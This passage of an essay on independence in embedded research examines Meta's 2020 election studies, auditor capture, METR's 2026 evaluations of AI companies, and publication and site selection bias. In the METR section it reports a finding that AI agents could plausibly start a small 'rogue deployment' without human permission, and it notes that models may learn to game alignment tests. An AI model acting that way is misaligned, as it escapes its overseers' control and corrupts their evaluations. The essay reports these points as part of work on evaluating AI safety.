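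He explained this judgment in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics never had the raw data on their own computers, as they normally would. Some wanted to invent new features and test whether these reduced polarization, but Meta wouldn't allow experiments that required new engineering, so the academics could only remove or reorder existing parts of Facebook.

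They also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. For one paper, they had asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta had refused to provide it for individuals. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another paper in the project was using. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a lack of candor. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything.

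Not everyone on the project agreed with Wagner. Andrew Guess of Princeton, a lead author on the study of chronological feeds, called the project "a successful model for collaboration," according to the university's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta credited the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence throughout." The academics controlled the text and were free to publish unfavorable results, which supports Guess's view. But Wagner's criticism seems fair too, because neither right would have helped them discover data that nobody had told them about.

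Another dispute concerns Meta's classifiers, the programs that decided which users were conservative or which posts were political. *Reply to González-Bailón et al.* argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings harder to replicate. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, two of the project's academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), rejected a similar claim that they had let industry control how they coded their variables, but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. The team did test some classifiers and publish the results, which doesn't make the classifiers independent but gives critics figures to check. On a sample of about 10,000 English-language Facebook posts that people had labeled, 83% of the posts the classifier called political were political, and it found 82% of all the political posts.

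### The emergency changes to the news feed

The most serious problem came to light in 2024. Around the election, Meta had made 63 temporary emergency changes to Facebook's news feed, known as "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes overlapped with the three-month experiments, but Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the paper on chronological feeds hadn't reported them.

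Under the contract terms discussed earlier, a change that reaches both groups is tolerable because the comparison stays fair. Meta made the break-glass changes for everyone, but they worked through the ranking algorithm, which the treatment group's chronological feed didn't use. They therefore cleaned up the control group's feed and probably did much less for the treatment group's.

This affects one of the paper's most quoted results, that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency changes caused that whole drop, were in place for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days and did not affect the chronological feed, the untrustworthy share under the ordinary algorithm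 would have been about 32% lower than in the chronological feed.

That figure is only a rough guide. Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently from the original paper and measured views of news, not of all posts. Their 24% also comes from comparing the periods before and after the election, when much else changed. They acknowledge that a surge of election misinformation may have made the drop look larger. So the emergency changes could account for a good part of the original gap, but probably not all of it.

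The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their overall conclusions stood. Their paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner recalled that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the team hadn't discussed them much.

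Both sides have a point. Meta hadn't kept the measures secret, it had an obvious reason to act during a tense election, and nothing suggests that it introduced them to influence the study. But Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) includes a log that outsiders pieced together from company announcements and other sources. Several of the log's entries for autumn 2020 come from a timeline by González-Bailón and colleagues. The 2023 paper should have included such a timeline and a separate estimate for the weeks before the emergency changes.

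The finding about attitudes holds up better than the one about content, because the evidence that polarization hadn't changed came from NORC's surveys rather than Meta's logs. People assigned the chronological feed also spent less time on Facebook and Instagram and more on TikTok and YouTube, which is good evidence that they really received it. It is still likely that switching volunteers to a chronological feed for three months in late 2020 had little effect on their political attitudes. The evidence that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation is much weaker.

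In the experiments on like-minded and untrustworthy sources, both groups kept an algorithmic feed, so the emergency changes shouldn't have biased the comparison in the same way, though they did weaken the treatment. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu described the experiment on untrustworthy sources as extra cleaning of a platform that Meta had already scrubbed. It removed about three of the roughly 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. "Untrustworthy" also meant a source that Meta's fact-checking partners had caught at least twice, so the finding that exposure was rare doesn't cover sources they missed.

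The result on votes is less settled. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that deactivating Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015 before the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes and 0.076 afterward, so they didn't count the effect as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta's own researchers had used looser standards when reporting benefits of Facebook. That complaint about Meta is fair, but the correction was still right, because a study with many outcomes can produce significant results by chance. In the advertising study, removing only the ads that campaigns had aimed at lists of particular people seemed to increase Trump's vote, with a p-value of 0.007, but removing all political ads did not. Allcott and colleagues concluded that the first result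 was probably a fluke.

### What an AI partnership should require

An AI company will have its own emergencies, and the researchers should be free to publish the dates of any urgent changes. They also need to ask how each change works, as well as who gets it. For example, a trial might compare a chatbot that remembers past conversations with one that doesn't, and in week five the company might improve the memory for "all users." This would affect only the group whose chatbot has memory, but the company's log would list it as a general update, just as Meta's emergency measures were general updates to the news feed.

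Unless the company freezes the model, it should record the versions of the model, hidden instructions, filters and memory settings used in every conversation. If the product sends some questions to a smaller model, the record should show that too. The company can keep its instructions private by recording only a hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word. If the code changes on October 9, for example, the researchers can see that the instructions changed and ask how.

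A stamp is still the company's own record, so the researchers should test it. Each day their test accounts could send the same 1,000 questions to each version of the chatbot, in random order. If one version normally refuses 10% of them and refuses 16% the next day, the change is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the stamp hasn't changed, either it is wrong or something it doesn't record has changed. The company shouldn't know which accounts are the test accounts, or it could treat them differently.

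The company should also keep a working copy of every model version used in the trial until the results are published and outsiders have had time to question them. Researchers could then replay a sample of the test questions. A chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, so they would compare rates of refusal or reassurance rather than exact words. An outsider would find it difficult to repeat tests on Facebook's 2020 feed, which no longer exists. Munger writes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that knowledge from online experiments "decays too rapidly because the object of study changes too rapidly." Saving the model would let someone check what the experiment tested, although it wouldn't stop that decay.

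The Instagram advertising error suggests that the company should keep the key linking research data to accounts, under a third party's control, until the outside researchers have reproduced the main results. Destroying the key too soon makes mistakes permanent. The company should then destroy it by a fixed date, because keeping it longer puts users at some risk.

The network-data episode also suggests that the company should give the researchers a catalog of the data it holds before they write their plan, so they don't have to guess what to ask. The catalog should define each variable and name someone who can explain it.

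The two sides should also agree in advance on what happens if a check fails. Restarting the trial is sometimes the best choice, but a company might prefer to do it quietly. If the researchers are allowed to publish only the run that passed, readers won't know how many failed before it. The researchers should report every run, the size of each group, the share of people who received the change each week, and the dates of all other changes. If the safeguard was poorly delivered and showed no effect, they should say that the trial didn't test it.

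## Recognizing and limiting capture

These checks all depend on researchers wanting to find problems. After two years in a company's offices, researchers who like the people there and hope to stay for a third year may look a little less hard. Researchers are captured when their questions, methods or reports shift toward the partner's interests. This rarely involves a bribe, and captured researchers may sincerely believe they are independent.

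Capture is hard to detect in any single report because nobody can observe what the same people would have written without the relationship. But it can happen in several ways, most of which leave some trace.

| Route | How it affects the research | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Researchers avoid results that could cost them the partner's money | Better results in studies the partner pays for than in other studies of the same product |
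| Hope of future access | Researchers soften a report so that the partner will invite them back | Criticism that shrinks between the draft and the final report, or that appears only after the relationship ends |
| Friendship and career moves | Researchers give friends or a likely employer the benefit of the doubt | Job histories, job talks, and milder judgments from people who later join the company |
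| Choice of questions | Researchers study what the partner is comfortable with | A list of finished studies that leaves out the product's most worrying features |
| Self-censorship | Researchers drop an unwelcome claim before anyone objects to it | Almost none, unless they keep a note of what they dropped |

These traces can have innocent explanations. MineduLAB tested a lot of text messages because school records made them cheap to study, and a report on the health-worry safeguard may be favorable because the safeguard works.

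When an experiment uses random assignment and follows a published plan, a researcher who is friendly to the company has few ways to change the main result. Capture is therefore more likely to affect which experiments take place and how the researchers describe them. An embedded assessor who judges whether a company's safeguards are adequate has much more room to be lenient.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

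The best evidence on payment comes from the Gujarat trial mentioned earlier. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to be replaced the following year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left 240 under the old one.

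Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee above the going rate. Independent technical teams revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings tended to fall just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in smoke, when 59% did. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the old system's false reports weren't mainly the work of a few dishonest people.

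The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction, probably because the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which received the reports, saved its harshest penalties, such as ordering a plant to close, for extreme violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts caused the effect, because every plant in the treatment group received all four. Testing all 16 combinations would have left about 30 plants in each. The accuracy bonus began a year after the other parts, but by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the repeat measurements, so comparing the two years doesn't isolate the bonus's effect. The parts may also depend on each other. For example, random assignment might achieve little if the plant still paid the auditor.

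An AI company could adopt only the least demanding part of the Gujarat reform, such as paying into a common fund, and cite Gujarat as evidence that its evaluators are now honest, even though the fund alone may not have made anyone there honest.

Pollution is also much easier to check. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney, but researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an AI model would resist human control. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether a model does well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. Two honest evaluators could disagree about that, so disagreement wouldn't show that one of them was captured.

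### Education studies that developers pay for

Researchers who test a program make dozens of choices that an auditor reporting a single pollution reading does not, such as whom to include, which test to give and which results to emphasize. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) examined whether these choices favor whoever pays for the research. It used studies of school programs from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research. An earlier version covered more than 150 studies, according to the education magazine Kappan.

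When the researchers compared studies of the same program, the effects were 1.7 times as large in studies the developer had conducted or funded as in independent ones. If independent studies found that a reading program raised scores by 0.10 standard deviations, the developer's studies would typically find about 0.17. A school could easily choose the worse of two programs if only that program's developer had tested it.

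Comparing studies of the same program matters because developers might test only their best products. Wolf and colleagues found that this didn't explain the gap, but they did find some evidence that developers were more likely to withhold disappointing results. Developers may also leave out students who are unlikely to benefit, or write their own tests.

A test written by the developer of an educational program can favor that program without anyone cheating, because it covers what the program taught. Best Evidence's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) summarizes an analysis by Cheung and Slavin of 645 studies of reading, math and science programs. Effects were roughly twice as large on tests the experimenters had made as on independent ones. If an AI company measures its health-worry safeguard with a classifier it also used to build the safeguard, the results will probably look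 better than those from a survey of users.

Wolf's team didn't randomly decide who would study each program, so some of the gap may have a less worrying cause. For example, developers may train teachers better than an independent researcher would. The larger effect would then be real, but schools couldn't expect to repeat it. The statistical controls may not have captured such differences. Wolf told The Hechinger Report (*The dark side of education research*) that there was probably some fraud, but not "across the board." Developers believe in their products and want a study that shows those products at their best.

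The same could happen to outside researchers who have helped an AI company design a safeguard, even if they have never taken the company's money, because they would be testing something that is partly their own work. Wolf and colleagues recommend pre-registration. It would also help if someone who had no part in designing the safeguard chose the main outcome to measure.

### METR's pilot with four companies

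In AI, the most detailed account of pressure on an evaluator comes from METR itself. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, it worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report*. Each company gave METR confidential information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

METR was investigating whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security measures. It expected that to change considerably within months.

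METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its confidential information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after they commented.

But METR also made several concessions. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information. Companies could remove or anonymize non-public details, and METR disclosed these changes only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It set itself a relatively high bar for contesting them. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explained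 that its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and a reader commented beneath its summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

The silent exit is the most troubling of these terms. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR found and left, the published report could have looked the same. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a reader cannot rule it out.

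METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this. The terms give some support to this, because no company could veto the report and METR would have disclosed any cuts it thought highly relevant. The claims it dropped were also marginal. This is a good defense of the main finding, which none of the four companies would have wanted to advertise, but a weaker defense of the report's overall tone. Leaving out claims that lack firm evidence is normally good practice, but if flattering claims face a lower standard than unflattering ones, the report will be too kind overall, even if every sentence is true.

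We know about the withheld claims only because METR disclosed them. An evaluator that made the same compromises but did not disclose them would look more independent, so punishing METR for its candor would be a mistake. The agreements that METR and others reached later in 2026 at least let evaluators disclose more about what companies had removed.

### The dispute over METR and Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed METR as an example of an embedded evaluator. Gyges replied that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company, citing METR's social ties, size, funding and lack of legal authority.

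METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. By that standard, METR would probably have to recuse itself. Gyges also thinks METR was never independent enough for "capture" to be the right word.

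METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that an organization of METR's size could even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

Part of the argument about funding is that the free model use METR accepts would be worth millions of dollars if METR could sell it. The rest concerns Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and several prominent METR employees used to work for the funder. METR has mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a Coefficient Giving-funded program at the RAND Corporation, a research organization.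 Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to end up at METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

METR's rules address the financial objections better than the social ones. METR lists a wide range of supporters, including the Audacious Project, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Anthropic therefore can't threaten METR's income directly. But METR's stated ban on gifts from AI companies' employees doesn't mention investors. Free model use is also a weak point because, under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't depend operationally on the company it evaluates.

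METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) drew attention to a disclosure in METR's November assessment of Anthropic that one of the evaluators was in talks with the company about a job. Readers can take that into account, but they can't tell whether the conflict affected the assessment. METR would have done better to take that person off it.

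The best evidence in METR's favor is its record of disagreeing with Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic nonetheless gave METR far deeper access five months later, and in November METR disagreed with it again, over the early-warning threshold.

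This record makes it unlikely that METR writes whatever Anthropic wants, although it doesn't rule out that METR has softened some findings. If capture has affected METR's reports, it has probably made them more favorable to Anthropic. Readers can therefore trust METR's criticisms of the company more than METR's reassurances about it.

Gyges is right that the social ties would disqualify a financial auditor. But few people can judge how an advanced model was trained, and most of them have worked at or alongside the same handful of companies. Excluding everyone with friends at Anthropic might leave evaluators who don't know what to look for. The staffing problem is also hard to solve without creating another problem, since Accenture has more than enough people but Anthropic pays it.

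Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had also attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members think that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so this criticism would often imply a bias against the companies. An evaluator could have both biases, overstating the dangers of AI in general while being too kind to the company it knows best.

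### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei's comparison with banking helps test whether legal power is enough to prevent capture. Some American bank supervisors work for years in the offices of the largest banks. Unlike METR, they have a legal right to be there, but they have still found it hard to stay independent of the banks.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff deferred too much to banks and hesitated to speak up. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs. Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to change her finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. Recordings she secretly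 made became public in 2014. The New York Fed denied that it had fired her over the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

Rotation is a common remedy. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, generally replaces the head of its team at a large bank after five years. If capture can begin within three weeks, a five-year rotation is far too slow to prevent it, but three weeks is also too short to learn how a bank works. Rotation is more useful for bringing in someone who has no reason to defend the previous supervisor's judgments.

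Rotating whole organizations may work better. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, on a schedule the banks don't control. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this schedule to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. The state examiners' leniency seemed to come mostly from concern for the local economy, and the researchers found no support for the idea that examiners hoped for jobs at the banks. So alternation can show that one examiner is more lenient than another, even if the usual explanation for the leniency is wrong.

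Banking also illustrates the risk that an organization will choose a lenient supervisor if it can. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, changed its legal status and so came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office. AI companies have even more freedom, because they can choose their evaluators without any such change.

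### Remedies for an embedded partnership

Nobody has tested these remedies on AI evaluators, and some would damage the partnership they are supposed to protect. Working inside a company is valuable largely because evaluators get to know its people and systems, which takes years, and strict distance would prevent that.

Changing how evaluators are paid is the easiest reform. Apollo Research generally charges a market rate to the organizations it works for. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it accepts no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in an organization has to stay out of its evaluation. These rules are sensible, but they wouldn't have solved the problem in Gujarat, where a plant could put pressure on an auditor without tying the fee to the result, because it could hire someone else next time.

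A common fund, which Anthropic has said it would prefer, deals with this better if companies can't leave after a bad report. They could commit to five years of contributions in proportion to their revenue. But the problem persists in another form if the companies control the fund's board or each company still picks its own evaluator. Donors to a charitable fund may also own shares in AI companies. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, doesn't require evaluators to disclose such stakes.

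Having a third party assign the evaluators is probably the most valuable part of the Gujarat package, because evaluators no longer get more work by pleasing a company. But this suits inspections better than partnerships, because a company would be reluctant to let a randomly chosen group run experiments on its product for five years, and there are too few qualified groups to choose from.

A compromise would be to let the company and the researchers choose each other, and have a third party assign a second team to check the researchers' work. This team would stay for a few weeks, be paid from the common fund and repeat a random sample of the analyses. The sample could be small. If the team repeats one analysis in five and the researchers have slanted ten, it has an 89% chance of repeating at least one of those ten. It could recompute an experiment's results exactly. For a judgment about risk,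 it could at least read the same evidence and write its own conclusion before seeing the first team's.

Rotation can then be slow. If the embedded team replaces a third of its members each year, it keeps its knowledge of the company while regularly bringing in people who haven't made friends there yet. This problem is milder in partnerships with governments, because elections and reshuffles replace the officials even when the researchers stay.

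Rules on evaluators' jobs should cover the time before and after an evaluation. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so it misses a recent job, past consulting or a pending offer. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman also notes that a researcher credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had recently left OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention this.

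Banning former employees for four years would exclude many of the people who best understand these companies. A better balance would be to require disclosure for four years and ban them from evaluating a former employer for the first one or two. Anyone who begins job talks with a company should leave its evaluation the same day. American law bars many senior bank examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the agency. A similar rule for embedded researchers would make a future job at the company less tempting, but it would also make recruitment harder for nonprofits, which already pay much less than AI companies.

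Using several evaluators helps only if they examine the same thing. METR, SecureBio and Accenture have different expertise, and if each examines a different part of Anthropic's work, a lenient evaluator won't stand out. Two groups could instead analyze the same experiment separately and give their conclusions to a third party before comparing them. The two groups should have different funders and preferably different social circles. Evaluators can also have ties to a competitor. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't rule out the arrangement. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter. They let experts with ties to a competing drug company discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected.

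Researchers could still avoid awkward questions despite these safeguards. A partnership could reserve one experiment a year for a question an outside panel chooses, and publish any questions the company refuses. Researchers could also keep a dated list of the claims they dropped from each report, with their reasons, and show it to the second team, which could check whether the dropped claims were mostly unflattering to the company.

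## Judging how far to believe the results

Most people who read about an experiment had no part in it. A regulator reading the report on the health-worry safeguard, for example, can't search the company's logs or ask its engineers what went wrong. Suppose the report states that the safeguard cut the share of users with the harmful pattern from 0.50% to 0.45%. The regulator needs to know whether that figure is right for this company, whether other experiments with less welcome results went unreported, and whether the safeguard would work elsewhere. It makes sense to ask in that order, because other companies can't use a figure that is wrong for the company that produced it.

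### Whether the figure is right for this company

With 297,000 users in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 0.015 to 0.085 percentage points, or 3% to 17% of cases. This is good evidence that the safeguard has some effect. But the company had decided that the safeguard would be worthwhile if it prevented 10% of cases, and the true figure could easily be 5%.

Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the two groups are alike in any one trial. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), distinguish between being right on average, over endless imaginary repetitions of a trial, and being close to the truth in the one trial that took place. A confidence interval is supposed to allow for chance differences between the groups, but it can fail when a treatment has a huge effect on a few people. Deaton and Cartwright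 simulated a treatment that had no effect on average but helped a few people enormously. The standard test should have wrongly found an average effect 5% of the time. It did so 14% of the time with 25 people in each group, and 6% of the time with 500.

This matters for outcomes such as hours of use or money spent, where one obsessive user can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. It matters much less for the safeguard trial, where each user either has the pattern or doesn't and so counts equally.

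Another check tests whether a treatment had no effect on anyone. Researchers repeatedly shuffle the group labels at random and count how often the shuffled data produce a gap as large as the real one. This doesn't solve the problem of a few extreme cases, because a treatment can help some people and harm others while its average effect is zero. Deaton and Cartwright describe how the economist Alwyn Young applied this check to 53 papers from leading economics journals. For 30% to 40% of the individual effects reported as significant, he couldn't rule out that the treatment had done nothing to anyone. In the safeguard trial, the researchers could generate 10,000 new random strings and recalculate the groups with each one. If the safeguard did nothing, about 50 of them would produce a gap as large as the reported one, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

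Random assignment also can't prevent problems that arise after people are assigned. People who can see which version they have may answer a survey differently, and a trial may find no effect because it failed to deliver the safeguard.

### Results that nobody published

A sound trial can still mislead if the researchers ran several others and published only the best. This is a form of publication bias, which occurs when researchers or journals are more likely to publish some results than others, usually the statistically significant ones.

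*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) measured how much this matters for nudges, small changes such as a reminder or a simpler letter. It compared trials in academic journals with similar ones run by two "nudge units" that work with American federal agencies and city governments. The units had kept a record of every trial they ran from 2015.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
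| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| People | About 505,000 | More than 23 million |
| Median number of people who got each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect the median test could reliably detect | 6.3 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| Average effect on the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

The average effect in the journals was six times as large as in the nudge units' trials. The journals contained over four times as many trials whose best result was statistically significant as trials whose best result fell a little short. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial without a significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as one with a significant result. Without this selection, the average in the journals would have been about 3.9 percentage points. Selective publication, made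 worse by low statistical power, therefore explains about 70% of the gap. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges, since academics more often spoke to people in person or redesigned the choice in front of them.

The 3.9 is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 7.6. The nudge units didn't repeat the academics' experiments, so the comparison can't show which published nudges would have failed at full size. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines two other influences on nudges at scale: how motivated people already were, and whether a nudge merely moves their effort from one useful activity to another.

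Low power does no harm by itself, because a collection of small trials will average out to the right answer if researchers publish all of them. It becomes a problem when they publish only the significant results. Suppose the safeguard truly reduces the pattern by 0.05 percentage points, and a company tests it on only 30,000 users in each group. The result will count as a significant success only if the measured reduction is at least 0.11 points, so every success the company publishes will exaggerate the benefit by a factor of two or more, even if the trial itself was run honestly.

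The same arithmetic helps a reader judge a whole partnership. Suppose that researchers at an AI company have registered twelve experiments of similar size and published seven, which reduced various harms by an average of 4 percentage points. If the other five averaged zero, the true average is:

(7 × 4 + 5 × 0) / 12 = 2.3 points

If the five missing results averaged −2 points, the average benefit would drop to 1.5 points. They would have to average −5.6 points to cancel the benefit. So a reader without the missing results can still conclude that the safeguards probably help, but doubt that they help by as much as 4 points.

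The five may be missing for ordinary reasons. One may still be running, and another may have collapsed when an engineer left. The researchers should give the reason for each. A registry also won't show unregistered experiments. A company could quietly try ten safeguards on small groups of users and then invite outsiders to test the one that looked best, so readers also need to know how many versions the company tried before the registered trial.

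The nudge units' records show that full disclosure is practical. The units had run 165 trials by July 2019, and 87% of the results had never appeared in a working paper or journal. But one of the units, the federal government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, publishes all its results itself. An embedded group at an AI company could keep a similar public list, giving each experiment's result or the reason there isn't one.

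Seeing every trial's result may also help people predict effects more accurately. DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and nudge practitioners to guess the average effect in the nudge units' trials, which was 1.4 percentage points. The median practitioner guessed 1.95 and the median academic guessed 4.0. Practitioners had presumably seen many more nudges fail.

### Partners that volunteer

In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on hardened arteries in the neck. Hospitals and surgeons could take part only if they had experience with the operation and a low death rate. The operation worked fairly well in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

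This is site selection bias, in which the places that take part in experiments differ from the places that later use the results. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) recounts the case and then measures the bias in the energy-saving program mentioned earlier. The company Opower mailed people reports that compared their energy use with their neighbors' and suggested ways to save. By February 2013, 58 American utilities had tested the reports in 111 RCTs covering 8.6 million households.

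Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites, with 508,000 households, to predict the savings at the other 101. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, a large error for a program that the press credited with saving about 2%. In a national program, the error would amount to $560 million to $920 million worth of electricity. An earlier academic experiment, on about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb, had found effects three to six times as large as those at the first ten sites.

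The early sites were unusual in several ways. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas joined sooner, and their customers responded more. Many utilities started with the households that used the most energy and had the most to save. For-profit utilities tended to wait until the program had been shown to work elsewhere, and their customers responded less. These were sensible and honest choices, since it makes sense to begin where a program will do the most good.

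Both the location of an experiment and the effort people put into it can bias the results. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) examines 633 policies that China's central government tried out in selected places between 1980 and 2020 before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. More than 80% of the experiments took place in areas that were better off than the rest. Officials' careers accounted for nearly half of this pattern, as local politicians with good prospects of promotion were keener to take part and ministers favored places run by their political allies.

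Local governments spent almost 5% more on the policy area concerned during a trial, but not when the policy went national. The central government didn't fully allow for this extra spending. A policy was also more likely to go national if a test site happened to receive a windfall from land sales during the trial, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. After the national launch, places that resembled the test sites benefited most.

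Trials run by independent researchers may have less site selection bias. Wang and Yang cite a study that found little of it in J-PAL's and IPA's trials of microcredit and of cash payments to poor families.

An AI company that volunteers for an experiment probably resembles an early Opower utility, and it may also put extra effort into the trial, as ambitious Chinese officials did. It could assign its best engineers to correct the detector's mistakes every morning, then move them to another project when the trial ends. A reader can check for this by comparing how many people maintained the safeguard during the trial with how many maintain it now.

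The company will also tend to offer features that it expects to do well. *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings* (Ahlin, 2023) analyzes a similar problem, in which an experimenter must find a site willing to try a treatment that might go badly. If sites agree only when they forecast a good result, an RCT can give a worse estimate of the average effect across all sites than a simple analysis of ordinary records.

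The bias can also go the other way, because the most careful company may have the least harm left to prevent. If the safeguard prevents a tenth of cases at every company, it lowers the rate by 0.05 percentage points where 0.5% of users have the pattern, but by 0.2 points where 2% do.

Checks inside the trial cannot show which way the bias runs. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) explains that random assignment happens after somebody has chosen the sites, so the estimate can be correct for those sites and wrong for the rest. Adding partners helps most if they differ. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) used data on mobile money in South Asia to compare ways of choosing sites. Policies based on carefully chosen sites did much better than policies based on random sites or on the sites with the largest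 expected effects. Researchers who can work with only two AI companies should probably choose one cautious company and one careless one over two cautious ones.

Careless companies are the least likely to volunteer. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on all leading AI companies to embed outside evaluators. If they all did, site selection would be a much smaller problem for assessments, but the letter isn't binding.

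### Whether it would work elsewhere

Economists have argued for years about how much an RCT can establish by itself. Deaton and Cartwright think the public, and sometimes researchers, trust RCTs too much. They argue that an estimate from a trial applies only to the people in that trial, and that using it elsewhere requires a separate argument, which often goes unstated.

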